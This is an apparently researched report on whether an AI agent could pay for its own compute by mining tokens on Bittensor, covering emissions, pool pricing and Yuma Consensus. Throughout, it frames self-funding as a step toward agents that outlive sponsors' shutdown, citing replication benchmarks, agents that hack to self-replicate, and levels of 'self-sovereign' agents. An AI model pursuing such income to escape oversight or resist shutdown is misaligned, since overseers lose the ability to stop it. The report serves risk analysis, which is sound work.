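# Could an AI agent pay for its own compute by earning tokens on networks such as Bittensor?

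## What the networks pay for, and what a self-funding loop would need

Bittensor is the largest of several blockchain networks that create new digital tokens and pay them to people who run, train or improve machine-learning models for the network. An applicant needs a cryptographic key and some tokens for the entry fee, but the chain itself doesn't require a name, employer or bank account. AI safety researchers have therefore begun to ask whether an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and acts through software tools with little supervision, could do this work and use the proceeds to pay for its own computers. This would be a self-funding loop, in which the agent spends what it earns on the compute it needs to run and keep earning, and so continues without a human sponsor.

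Suppose an agent holds a cryptocurrency wallet and rents a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. Chutes, which operates Bittensor's leading market for running models, rents out a 96-gigabyte RTX Pro 6000 for $2.25 an hour, or $54 a day. Bittensor's main token, TAO, traded at $264.83 on 7 September 2026, as Bevah reported in *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (2026). At that price, a day's rent was about a fifth of a TAO. The network creates roughly 3,600 TAO a day, so the agent would need to earn less than one part in 17,000 of that to cover the rent. It is much less clear whether a newcomer can win even that small a share, and what else it has to pay for besides the GPU.

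### Tokens and the people who receive them

A blockchain is a public ledger of signed messages. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), you own a bitcoin when a valid signed message on the ledger names your address as the recipient, which lets you sign the same amount over to somebody else. This definition does not require the owner to be a person. A wallet is the software that keeps the signing keys. Bittensor accounts are also pairs of keys, and Bittensor's *The network* distinguishes a "coldkey", which controls funds, from a "hotkey", which signs day-to-day work.

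A token is worth whatever buyers will pay for it. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes tokens of this kind as currency, incentive and investment at once. Their role as an investment matters to an agent that pays for compute in dollars, because investor demand for TAO moves the price at which the agent sells.

Bittensor splits its work among subnets, separate markets that each have their own task, scoring rules and token. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 active subnets in March 2026. A subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring rules. Miners do the task, and validators test the miners and submit the scores that determine the miners' pay. Stakers commit tokens to a validator, which gives weight to the validator's scores, and receive a share of the validator's earnings.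 Under the default split in Bittensor's *Emissions*, miners receive 41% of a subnet's payout, validators and their stakers another 41%, and the owner 18%.

Bittensor's miners produce whatever the subnet owner has chosen to buy, which may be answers from a language model, storage, GPU time or predictions. The word "miner" is misleading because it comes from Bitcoin, where miners compete to add blocks to the ledger. On Bittensor, a non-profit called the Opentensor Foundation validates the blocks, according to Bittensor's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, and miners have no role in the ledger.

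### One request, from validator to payment

Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, is the easiest case to follow. A validator's client program sends a small data object to the miner's server. In an example from Bittensor's *Understanding Neurons*, the object contains the conversation so far, which the miner cannot alter, and an empty field for the completion. The miner runs the model, writes the answer in that field and returns the object to the validator.

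The validator may have written the request itself, as a test, or may be relaying it for a paying customer. On Chutes, customers' requests pass through the validator to anonymous miners. On engy, another inference subnet, a gateway routes the requests, and the miner must return a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each answer, as evidence that the promised model produced it. Miners on these subnets do not find their own customers or set prices. Only validators can score miners, so, as Bittensor's *Mining* notes, miners have no reason to serve anyone else.

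The result goes into the miner's record, which Chutes by default scores over seven days, and the miner receives no payment when it returns the answer. The amount of computing a miner delivered makes up 55% of the score, the number of successful requests 25%, and the range of different applications it kept running 15%. Validators then submit their scores to the chain, where an algorithm called Yuma Consensus turns them into payments. At the end of each cycle, which lasts about 72 minutes by default, the chain credits the miner with alpha, the subnet's own token, in the form of stake. To pay a bill in dollars, the miner has to swap the alpha for TAO in the subnet's trading pool and then sell the TAO. A new miner may earn nothing at first, because validators take a while to start sending it requests.

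The customer's fee and the miner's pay are separate flows, and on Chutes the miner's pay has been far larger. Wu puts Chutes' token rewards at 20 to 40 times its revenue from customers. Chutes gives a more favorable figure, with revenue covering 30 to 40% of its daily costs, according to TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS*. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one sets revenue against tokens paid out and the other against costs, and they may describe different months. On either figure, most of the money comes from newly created tokens, and ultimately from the people who buy them. An agent mining there would still depend on human money, but it would come from many investors who do not know the agent exists instead of from one sponsor.

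### Why researchers watch the compute bill

Most agents run on computers that somebody else pays for, and they stop running when that person stops paying. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for agents, argues that agents need financial autonomy to end this dependence on human sponsors, and that they should be allowed to spend part of their revenue on renting GPUs.

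The same dependence is useful for safety, since it gives someone a reason to notice the agent and a way to shut it down. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for autonomous replication, includes obtaining resources among the four abilities an agent would need. The others are copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on new machines, and staying there. Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents", and list detecting and stopping them on infrastructure that no single party controls as an open research problem.

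An agent could also steal compute. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models replicated by hacking. An agent that can break into machines has less need for income. But the owner of a hacked machine wants it back, while a compute provider has no such reason to cut off a paying customer, so paid compute deserves separate attention.

Spending cryptocurrency on compute is already practical. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells inference from open-weight models for cryptocurrency and does not require an account. It is uncertain whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its compute.

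Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a detailed account of what independence would take. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself going by obtaining and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without needing people to take a continuing part. They describe four levels on the way there:

1. A tool-assisted agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and means of payment.
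2. An economically self-sustained agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least what it spends.
3. A replication-persistent agent starts new copies of itself faster than others can take them down.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

Token income matters mainly for the step from Level 1 to Level 2. An agent at Level 2 could still be controlled. Qu and colleagues point to a "choke point" at that level, because the agent still runs on a particular host or through a particular account, and whoever controls that host or account can switch the agent off however much money it has. Allen and colleagues make a similar argument against the marketing of "agentic wallets", which they say automate an agent's payments but make the agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down.

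### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the threshold for Level 2 as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a day or a week. The costs over the same period are the agent's own inference (C_inf), outside tools and paid interfaces (C_tool), rented servers and storage (C_cloud), cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx), and money wasted on failed attempts (C_retry).

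For a miner on a token network the terms need some rearranging. Revenue arrives in a token whose price moves, the miner loses part of it in selling, and there is an entry fee that Qu and colleagues' general formula does not list separately. Per day, the condition becomes roughly:

E[a × p × (1 − s)] ≥ H + C_inf + F/L + C_other

Here, a is the number of tokens earned, p is their price in dollars, and s is the fraction lost to fees and to the fall in price that the sale causes. H is the rent for the hardware that serves the subnet. F is the registration burn, the non-refundable price of a miner's slot, and L is the number of days the miner keeps it. C_other covers tools, failed attempts and the small server that runs the agent's own program.

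H and C_inf are separate terms because the agent always has two compute costs. A GPU that is busy serving customers is not free to run the agent. Chutes' most secure machines rely on attestation, the chip's cryptographic proof of what hardware and software the machine is running, and they accept only software that Chutes has signed. An agent could rent such a machine and earn from it, but could not run itself there. On subnets with looser rules, the agent could use spare capacity for its own inference, but it could not sell that capacity at the same time. It could also buy inference from a subnet at the ordinary customer price.

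The agent would need roughly $78 a day, before entry and selling costs. The serving GPU costs $54 a day at Chutes' price. Running the agent's own inference all day adds $24, based on the operating cost of about a dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, under certain configurations. If a miner's alpha converted to 0.25 TAO a day, it would have earned about $86 a day in March 2026, when Maymin put TAO at about $345, and covered these costs. At September's price of $264.83, the same work would earn $66, and the agent would lose $12 a day. The 0.25 is an invented figure, chosen to be near break-even, but the price change is real, and the September price came on a day when TAO had risen by more than 8%.

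The condition also covers only the expected surplus. An agent can meet it and still run out of money in a bad fortnight, so it needs a reserve. It needs starting money too, because rent and the registration burn are due before the first token arrives.

Qu and colleagues accept that covering costs is hard at present and that evidence of agents doing it over long periods is limited. They reply to sceptics that self-funding need not be general or continuous, since an agent could support itself with a narrow kind of work or operate only when it is profitable. Token networks suit narrow work well because a subnet is a narrow market with a published scoring rule. But operating intermittently is risky on a full subnet, where a newcomer takes the slot of the participant with the lowest earnings. A miner that switches off to wait for better prices may have to pay to re-enter.

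### Hardware, skill and capital

An agent could earn on these networks in three ways, and the weight of the two compute bills differs a great deal between them.

The hardware route, used in the example, is to rent or own GPUs or disks and supply them to a subnet. Serving makes up most of the cost. The agent's thinking adds probably well under $24 a day once the server is running smoothly, because a working server needs few decisions. But many other people can rent the same GPU and run the same open model, so it is hard to see what advantage an agent would have over them, apart from not needing a salary.

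Other subnets pay for skill, for example in prediction or in producing a better model. On these subnets, the agent's main cost is its own inference, and a more capable agent can in principle earn more from the same hardware. Progress in AI should therefore help most directly here. These subnets are also riskier, since an agent can spend heavily on inference and produce an entry that earns nothing.

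Capital is the third source. A staker commits tokens to a validator and collects a share of the validator's earnings, without needing a GPU or doing any tasks. If staking returned a steady 10% a year, an agent with $24 a day of inference to cover and no other costs would need about $88,000 at stake. (The rate is hypothetical, and the calculation ignores changes in the token's price.) The agent would count as self-funding from then on, but whoever provided the $88,000 would still be a sponsor who had paid its bills in advance, although one who may no longer be able to take the money back.

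### Breaking even, topping up and paying for copies

An agent that covers its costs is easy to confuse with one whose owner quietly subsidizes it, because both hold wallets, earn something and pay their bills on time. Bittensor's ledger records what each miner earns but not what its GPU costs, and if an owner pays the cloud provider by credit card, that payment does not appear on the chain. Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive benchmark measures agents' revenue and operating costs together. Without both figures, it is hard to tell whether an agent that reportedly "earned" some sum could have kept running without its owner's money.

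Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax, because developers have more reason to build agents that pay them. The tax would add to the agent's costs, and a developer who shares the wallet could stop the agent by withdrawing the funds.

To pay for copies of itself, an agent must earn more than it needs to break even. A second GPU miner needs its own hardware, inference and slot, plus enough cash to last until its first earnings. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that attempts this in content delivery. A person starts one node, and the nodes then buy servers for their own copies according to economic parameters that each copy inherits. The project ran its unmodified code against a replica of the Bitcoin network and of the market for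 rented servers. This is a fair test of whether software can handle the purchasing and copying unaided, but a much weaker test of whether real customers would pay enough to keep the copies running.

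## How new tokens are created, divided and turned into money

Bittensor creates TAO and alpha on separate schedules. Miners receive alpha, so a miner's dollar income depends on how much alpha its subnet creates, the share that goes to miners, the price of alpha in TAO, and the price of TAO in dollars.

### Two halving schedules

The chain adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. Each block creates 0.5 TAO, which gives the 3,600 TAO a day used earlier. Until 14 December 2025, each block created 1 TAO. The rate halved because total issuance had reached 10.5 million TAO, half of the 21 million cap. It will halve again at 15.75 million, when half of the remainder has been issued.

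The next halving will probably come later than December 2029. At the full rate of 3,600 a day, Bittensor would issue the 5.25 million TAO between the two thresholds in 1,458 days, reaching the second threshold that month. But Bittensor "recycles" some of the TAO that users pay in registration burns and transaction fees, subtracting it from total issuance so that it can be issued again. On 11 August 2026, Bittensor's documentation listed total issuance as 11.22 million TAO, about 140,000 less than the full rate would have produced since the first halving. If recycling continues at that pace, the second halving will come in the autumn of 2030.

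A forecast of a halving in "late 2026 or 2027" therefore can't be right for TAO, though it could be right for alpha. Each subnet's alpha has its own cap of 21 million and its own halvings, at the same thresholds, counted from the subnet's launch. A young subnet creates up to 1 alpha per block for its participants and up to 1 more for its trading pool. A subnet that had created 2 alpha in every block since alpha began in February 2025 would reach its first halving, at 10.5 million, in February 2027, so "late 2026" looks too early even for alpha. Most subnets will take longer, because the chain limits how much alpha goes into the pool and lowers that limit as a subnet ages. Targon, one of the older subnets, had issued 5.91 million alpha by August and was adding about 1.14 per block, which would bring its first halving in early 2028.

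A TAO halving doesn't change how much alpha a miner receives, but it reduces the TAO that flows into the pool where the miner sells that alpha. An alpha halving cuts the alpha the miner receives by half, while its GPU rent stays the same. The alpha price might rise to compensate, but the protocol doesn't guarantee this.

### Which subnets get the new TAO

Bittensor's rule for dividing new TAO among subnets has changed several times since the start of 2025. Before February 2025, there was no alpha, and miners received TAO directly. A committee of large validators voted on each subnet's share, so a miner's income depended on what those validators thought of its subnet.

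On 13 February 2025, an upgrade called Dynamic TAO gave every subnet its own token, known as alpha, and replaced the vote with alpha prices as the way to divide new TAO among subnets. A subnet whose alpha price made up 5% of the sum of all alpha prices received 5% of the new TAO. Miners now had a token to sell, and its price determined both the value of their pay and how much TAO went into their subnet's pool.

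In November 2025 staking flows replaced prices as the basis for subnet emissions. Maymin describes the measure as a moving average, with a half-life of 30 days, of the TAO that people staked in a subnet minus the TAO they took out. TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes* outlined a version before the change in which a subnet with zero or negative net flow would receive nothing. Selling alpha counts as taking TAO out, so an agent that sold its whole income every day to rent a GPU would have reduced its own subnet's net flow by the full amount of its sales. A miner with other income could have kept its alpha and avoided that reduction.

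The flow rule lasted until June 2026, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*, when the network went back to prices with an added penalty:

share_i = p_i(1 − b_i) / Σ_j p_j(1 − b_j)

Here p_i is a moving average of subnet i's alpha price, and b_i is its miner burn, the fraction of the last cycle's miner pay that went to the owner's keys and that the chain withheld. If two subnets have the same average price, but one withholds half its miners' pay and the other withholds none, the first gets half as much TAO as the second. Selling still hurts the subnet under this rule, but only to the extent that it lowers the average price. The average moves slowly and starts near zero for a new subnet, so a miner who joins a promising subnet early may wait weeks before the subnet's price brings in much TAO.

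The June formula is no longer the whole rule. In July 2026 Bittensor added an "emission gate", which multiplies each subnet's share s by

gate = 1 / (1 + (θ/s)³)

and then rescales all the shares so that they add up to one. The midpoint θ is by default the 32nd-highest share. A subnet exactly at θ keeps half of its weight. One with twice that share keeps 89%, and one with half of it keeps only 11%. In the documentation's August preview, a subnet called Minos had 6.6% of the TAO before the gate and 8.7% after it, because it picked up part of what smaller subnets lost.

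Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) calculated the effect from the prices of all 126 subnets at the time. The share going to the 94 subnets below the threshold fell from 38.4% to 12.5%, while the top eight's share rose from 32.8% to 52.7%. The lowest-ranked subnets get between 1% and 5% of what they would have received in proportion to price. The change was meant to stop funding idle subnets, but it also cuts support for miners who do real work on unpopular ones.

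These settings may not last either. According to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)*, governance can change the height of the bar or the steepness of the cut, and either change alters every subnet's emission at once. The same source describes a separate switch that can set a subnet's TAO to zero whatever its price. An agent that commits to a year of GPU rent based on today's formula risks having the formula change before the year ends. No version since early 2025 has lasted a full year unchanged.

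### The miner's part, in alpha and in TAO

A subnet's owner, miners and validators share its alpha. In July, Bittensor's documentation still described the split as fixed at 18% for the owner and 41% each for miners and validators, but since October 2026 this has been only the default. An upgrade described in Bittensor's *Releases* lets the owner choose the split once a week, as long as the owner takes no more than 33%, validators no more than 50%, and miners at least 33%. An owner who lowered the miners' share from 41% to 33% would cut their earnings by about a fifth for the same work. The upgrade didn't change existing payouts, and competition for good miners may discourage owners from making such a cut, but anyone forecasting an agent's revenue now has to allow for one.

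Owners can also lengthen the payment cycle from the default 72 minutes to as much as seven days. The chain pays whoever holds the slot when the cycle ends, so a miner that loses its slot on the sixth day of a seven-day cycle gets nothing for those six days, even though it has already paid the rent.

Miners' combined earnings are commonly estimated at 41% of 3,600 TAO, or 1,476 TAO a day. Taking 41% of daily emission was fairly accurate when miners received TAO directly, but it is now only a rough measure. New TAO now goes into the pools, where it serves as liquidity or buys alpha, and miners receive newly created alpha instead.

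The market value of that alpha gives another estimate. A subnet at the full rate creates 7,200 alpha a day for its participants, and 41% of this is 2,952 alpha. In the August snapshot, the alpha prices of all eligible subnets added up to 1.30 TAO. Multiplying 2,952 by 1.30 gives about 3,840 TAO a day, 2.6 times the first estimate. This estimate assumes that every subnet uses the default split and creates alpha at the full rate, and it ignores miner burn, so actual pay was lower.

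It also assumes that miners can sell at the quoted price. Owners, validators and stakers receive alpha too. At August's prices, everyone's alpha for the day was worth about 9,360 TAO, while the network created 3,600. They can't all sell at those prices unless someone else brings in the other 5,760 TAO, so much of the quoted value depends on the fact that most recipients don't sell on the same day.

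### What a pool pays for alpha

A subnet's trading pool holds a reserve of TAO (R_T) and a reserve of alpha (R_A). A seller adds alpha, and a formula sets how much TAO comes out, so the seller does not have to find a buyer. When the two sides of the pool have equal weight, the product of the reserves stays the same before and after the trade:

(R_T − ΔT)(R_A + Δa) = R_T·R_A

Solving for ΔT gives the TAO that a sale of Δa alpha returns, before fees:

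ΔT = R_T·Δa / (R_A + Δa)

The weights on Bittensor start out equal and drift a little as the chain adds liquidity, so the formula is a close approximation.

In August, Targon's pool held 136,635 TAO and 2,413,022 alpha, for a quoted price of 0.0566 TAO per alpha. The agent in the earlier example needs about $78 a day, which is 0.41 TAO, or 7.2 alpha, with TAO at its mid-November price of $192. Selling that much would lower the price the agent gets by about 0.0003%. Maymin puts the median reserve in the smallest third of subnets at about 540 TAO. In a pool of that size, selling 0.41 TAO worth of alpha each day would lose less than 0.1%, while saving up a month's alpha and selling it all at once would lose about 2%.

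Other people's selling is a larger danger to the agent than its own trades, which cost it almost nothing. Targon's miners together receive 2,952 alpha a day. If they sold it all in one trade, they would get 166.95 TAO, slightly less than the 167.15 TAO it is worth at the quoted price. But the alpha they sold would stay in the pool, so the next day's sale would start from a lower price. If they sold this much every day and nobody bought any alpha, the price would be 7% lower after 30 days and 52% lower after a year. An agent that only just broke even at the start would run out of money long before the year ended.

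So a miner who sells steadily needs steady buyers, and the chain itself is one. In an older subnet, the limit on new alpha for the pool leaves some of the subnet's TAO unspent, and the chain uses it to buy alpha. In the August snapshot, Targon had about 0.03 TAO per block left over, or 214 TAO a day, which was more than the value of all the alpha its miners received in a day. The alpha that miners, owners, validators and stakers together received that day was worth 408 TAO. If they had all sold, outside buyers would have had to supply the remaining 194 TAO.

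If a subnet's alpha price falls for long enough, its share of new TAO also falls, so the chain has less to buy alpha with when that buying is most needed. Below the gate, the chain buys very little alpha. A newcomer would probably find less competition on unpopular subnets, but their alpha is also the most likely to lose its buyers.

A subnet's customers can also fund purchases of its token indirectly. Learn Bittensor's *Subnet Stake Burn* describes how an owner can send TAO into the pool and permanently destroy the alpha it buys. If the owner does this with customers' money, sales of the service create demand for the token. TAO Daily's *Tao Templar Breaks Down the Burn Types on Bittensor* counts only six such programs among roughly 126 active subnets, including one at the GPU subnet Lium that destroys about $13,000 of its token a day. On other subnets, the buyers are mostly investors who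 expect the price to rise and may stop buying at any time.

A miner that keeps its alpha also risks having it converted to TAO at a time and price it did not choose. Bittensor allows only 128 subnets, so when the network is full, a new subnet replaces the worst performer. TAO Daily's *No More Free Lunch on Failed Subnets* explains that the failed subnet's tokens are then converted back to TAO and shared among the alpha holders, who may get something back.

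### The price of TAO in dollars

After the sale the agent has TAO, but its compute provider charges dollars. The table applies four TAO prices from 2026 to the earlier example, in which a miner earned 0.25 TAO a day and needed $78.

| Date in 2026 | Price of TAO | What 0.25 TAO was worth | TAO needed for $78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | about $345 | $86 | 0.23 |
| Late July | about $190 | $48 | 0.41 |
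| 7 September | $264.83 | $66 | 0.29 |
| 16 November | $192.07 | $48 | 0.41 |

The March price comes from Maymin and the September price from Bevah. The July price comes from a German advertorial, *Bittensor Prognose 2026, TAO fällt auf 190 Dollar* (2026), which is a poor source for anything except the price. In July and November, the miner's income would not have covered the $54 for the GPU, let alone the cost of running the agent itself.

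The November price followed a one-day fall of 10.9% from $215.66. *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the drop to a general retreat from cryptocurrency and finds no sudden change in Bittensor's technology to explain it. If that is right, the value of an agent's income can fall by a tenth in a day for reasons unrelated to its work or its subnet. Prices have probably fallen further since. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *比特币大跌12%，市值跌破万亿美元* (2026) that on 5 December bitcoin dropped 12.4% to about $44,800 and several smaller tokens lost more than a quarter of their value.

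Working on several subnets and holding a mixture of their tokens would protect an agent less if the tokens' prices move together. Maymin studied daily prices for 128 subnets from February 2025 to March 2026. He tested whether average returns could be explained by three factors, which were the market as a whole, the size of the subnet, and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). He grouped the subnets into 12 portfolios by size, emissions and past returns, and could not reject the hypothesis that the three factors explained all of the portfolios' average returns (p = 0.21). He does not report correlations between individual tokens. Failing to reject a model over 13 months is fairly weak support for it, and Maymin discloses that he co-owns a project on Bittensor.

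Maymin's figures for the whole market are more relevant to the agent's problem. The daily return on an equal-weighted basket of all the subnet tokens, measured in TAO, had a standard deviation of 4.11%. If the tokens moved independently, their ups and downs would largely cancel out in a basket that size, so much of the movement must have been shared. His averages and t-statistics imply that the standard deviation was about 5.7% a day up to September 2025 and about 1% after that, so a mixture of alpha tokens was fairly steady against TAO by early 2026.

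This helps less than it seems to, because every alpha price is in TAO. When TAO falls by a tenth against the dollar, the dollar value of the whole mixture falls with it unless alpha prices rise in TAO. Maymin's results imply that the same mixture moved by about 7% a day in dollars over the full period. Spreading its work across subnets would protect an agent from the failure of one subnet, but it would need a slot on each. To protect itself from a fall in TAO, the agent would have to sell quickly and keep its reserve in dollars or in a token tied to the dollar.

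Holding alpha did pay off for some investors. In Maymin's data, the smallest third of subnets outperformed the largest third by 1.01% a day before trading costs. After subtracting the cost of trading in such thin pools, the advantage remained for a $10,000 portfolio but disappeared at $100,000. An agent with modest savings would fall in the range where the strategy worked in his calculations. But the advantage fell from 1.17% to 0.51% a day after the TAO halving, and Maymin's data end before the gate took most of the new TAO away from low-priced subnets.

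### Paying for compute without selling first

An agent might be able to spend its earnings directly on Bittensor, where some of what it needs is for sale. For example, an agent mining on one subnet could buy the use of a language model from Chutes, which charges by the token (here a small piece of text, not a coin), according to the blog Own Your Mind.

An agent that pays for compute in cryptocurrency still bears the price risk if the provider sets its prices in dollars. If a GPU costs $54 a day, a fall in TAO from $265 to $192 raises the daily bill from 0.20 to 0.28 TAO, whether the agent sells the TAO on an exchange or pays the provider directly with it. Only a price fixed in TAO or alpha would protect the agent, and a provider that pays for electricity and hardware in dollars has little reason to offer one for long.

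FlameWire, a subnet that sells access to blockchain data, shows how such payments can reach miners. It does not sell GPU time, so it could supply only a small part of what an agent needs. According to FlameWire's *Buybacks & Treasury*, developers can buy credits with TAO or other tokens, including the dollar-linked USDC, and about once a day the project swaps all the fees for its own alpha. Customers' payments are therefore used to buy alpha in the same pool where FlameWire's miners sell it.

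Bittensor plans to build something similar into the chain. Its release list includes an upcoming upgrade with dollar-valued "service credits" that users create by burning a subnet's alpha. A miner could then turn its pay into credit for a subnet's services without selling alpha for TAO and then TAO for dollars. Burning alpha takes no TAO out of the pool, so it should also push the price down less than a sale would. The agent would still be exposed to the alpha price until it burned the tokens. The credits would pay only for what subnets offer, so an agent that runs on a proprietary model would still have to pay that model's developer.

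The planned credits would also have designated spenders and daily spending caps, so a human owner could let an agent buy compute up to a fixed amount each day while keeping control of the tokens behind the credits.

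## How validators' scores set a miner's pay

At the end of each payment cycle, Yuma Consensus turns validators' scores into shares of the alpha set aside for a subnet's miners. The agent in the earlier example needs $78 a day. With alpha at August's average price and TAO at its mid-November price, that is about 39 alpha, or 1.3% of the daily total for miners on a subnet that pays at the full rate. A subnet has 256 slots by default, so an equal split would give each slot about 0.4%, and the agent would need more than three times that. On Targon, where alpha is worth more, it would need only 0.24%.

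### Whose scores count

A validator's influence depends on its stake weight. This is the amount of alpha staked with the validator on the subnet, plus 0.18 for each TAO staked with it on the "root" network, which belongs to no single subnet. A validator with 10,000 alpha and 10,000 TAO has a stake weight of 11,800. The chain excludes validators with a stake weight below 1,000 and those that have not updated their scores recently. Of the rest, the 128 with the most stake weight hold permits to score, and the chain recalculates that list every cycle.

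Next, the chain discards some scores. Participants can't score themselves, except for the subnet's owner. A score also doesn't count if the validator set it before the miner's latest registration, so a newcomer who takes over an evicted miner's slot starts with no scores.

The chain then rescales each validator's scores so that they add up to one. For example, if a validator gives three miners raw scores of 50, 30 and 20, these become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If a newcomer matches the best of them, the four scores become 0.33, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.33, because the newcomer's share reduces everyone else's. For the same reason, any miner's pay, including the newcomer's, will fall if its rivals improve while its own work stays equally good.

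### From scores to a share of the pay

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the remaining steps. Write S_i for validator i's share of the stake and W_ij for the rescaled score it gives miner j. The consensus score for miner j is the highest level that validators with at least half the stake support:

C_j = the largest w for which the validators with W_ij ≥ w hold at least half the stake

The chain cuts, or "clips", any score above C_j down to C_j. The miner's rank is the stake-weighted sum of the clipped scores, and its share of the pay is its rank divided by the sum of all miners' ranks:

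R_j = Σ_i S_i × min(W_ij, C_j)

I_j = R_j / Σ_k R_k

Suppose three validators score a new miner as follows.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score | Score after clipping | Contribution to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| B | 35% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only A supports a score of 0.10, and A has less than half the stake. A and B together hold 75% of the stake and both support at least 0.02, so the consensus is 0.02. The miner's rank is 0.015, but would have been 0.047 without clipping.

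Clipping reduces this miner's pay a little less than it reduces its rank, because other miners' ranks fall too. If all the clipped ranks on the subnet added up to 0.75, this miner would receive 2% of the pay. Without clipping, the ranks would add up to one and it would receive 4.7%.

Clipping is needed because A might own the miner, and without it any large validator could direct pay to its own machines by giving them high scores. Bittensor tested the rule in simulations with 512 participants, including 64 validators. An honest group held 60% of the stake and a colluding group held 40%. When honest validators agreed perfectly about each miner, the honest group kept its share of the stake as long as it did 60% of the useful work. When their scores varied by 40% around the average, it had to do 73% of the work to keep its share. According to Bittensor, scores on real subnets usually vary by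 20% to 40%. Clipping therefore protects less well where quality is subjective, and it assumes that honest participants hold most of the stake.

The algorithm cuts a validator's unusually high score whether the validator is favoring a friend or has spotted a good miner before the others have, which hurts honest newcomers. It doesn't raise scores that are too low, so C's zero doesn't change.

### Waiting for half the stake

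In the example, C may have given the miner zero because C had not tested it yet. That lowers the miner's pay, but if B had not tested the miner either, the miner would earn nothing. Only A's 40% would support a score above zero, so the consensus would be zero and A's score would be clipped to zero, even though A is the largest validator and rated the miner highly.

If C then tested the miner and also gave it 0.10, A and C together would hold 65% of the stake. The consensus would rise to 0.10 and the rank to 0.065, even with B still at zero. C, with a quarter of the stake, would have moved the miner from no pay to a rank more than four times the one in the table. Once validators with half the stake support a newcomer, each validator that hasn't tested it lowers its rank only by the amount that validator would have contributed.

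If one validator holds more than half the stake, its score is the consensus. Other validators can pull the miner's rank below that level but can't raise it above. If the large validator hasn't tested the miner, the miner earns nothing, however the others score it, and the agent still pays $54 a day for the GPU.

Some subnets may not keep using Yuma. In late November 2026, Bittensor listed a guide to "Null consensus", an alternative for large subnets, along with checks to complete on the test network before it is approved on the main network.

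### Do bonds favor established miners?

Yuma Consensus pays validators by a different calculation, which uses "bonds". A validator's bond to a miner is its claim on the dividends which that miner's success generates. The bond for the current cycle is the validator's part of the miner's stake-weighted score:

ΔB_ij = S_i W̃_ij / Σ_k S_k W̃_kj

By default, W̃ is the clipped score. In the example, A contributes 0.008 of the miner's 0.015 and B contributes 0.007, so A's bond is 53% and B's is 47%. Although A gave the miner five times B's score, it got no more bond per unit of stake. The part of A's score above consensus added nothing to its bond, so A would have done better to spread that part over other miners.

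The chain smooths bonds over time. Each cycle, by default, a bond moves 10% of the way from its old value to the new one. If C later joins the others in scoring the miner 0.02, its bond should eventually be 25%, but it will be only 2.5% after one cycle and about 13% after seven, or a little over eight hours. A validator's dividends are the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that miner's share of the pay:

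D_i = Σ_j B_ij × I_j

A and B therefore earn extra for a while because they recognized the miner before C did.

Two miners with the same scores receive the same pay, however long each has been mining. In the formulas, a miner's share of the pay, I_j, depends on stake and clipped scores, not on bonds. The code that Bittensor publishes with the formulas also calculates miners' pay before bonds. This contradicts Bittensor's mining guide, which says that an established miner earns more than an identical newcomer until the newcomer's bonds have built up.

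Other Bittensor pages are also inconsistent about who benefits from bonds, so the formulas and code are a better guide to what the chain does. Bittensor writes in an explanation of the newer Yuma 3 that a stronger bond brings better rewards "for both parties", while Bittensor's *bonds_moving_avg*, which documents the smoothing setting, connects bonds only with validators' dividends.

Established miners could still earn more, as the mining guide says, for reasons unrelated to bonds. Validators may not have tested a newcomer yet, and a subnet's scoring code may reward a long record. Chutes, for example, scores miners on seven days of work. After one day, a newcomer that works at the same rate as an established miner has a seventh as much computing counted. If its pay rose in proportion, it would lose roughly three days' income before it caught up. An agent should budget for such a delay, whose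 length it can find in the subnet's code, but it would be a mistake to wait for bonds to mature.

Bonds affect newcomers indirectly, through validators' incentives. Under the default settings, a validator that finds a good miner before anyone else earns no bond from it, because the consensus is still zero. Bittensor designed Yuma 3 to reward early discovery but lists it as off by default. It also says the penalty for scoring above consensus applies under either version, so an owner who wanted to pay for discoveries would apparently have to both turn on Yuma 3 and lower that penalty.

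### A few validators hold most of the stake

How quickly a newcomer can win the support of validators holding half the stake depends on how few validators hold most of it. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how concentrated stake was, using 6,664,830 daily records covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. The median share of stake held by the top 1% of wallets was 90%.

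Those figures somewhat overstate the concentration that matters here, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need stake to work. But even among validators alone, the top 1% in a subnet held 65% of the validators' stake on average. A newcomer may therefore need to satisfy only one or two validators, which it can do quickly, but only if they test it.

Lui and Sun also found that, in most subnets, miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their own stake and only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. They conclude that stake drives miners' earnings and that subnets reward quality poorly. If so, a capable agent without money to stake would earn little.

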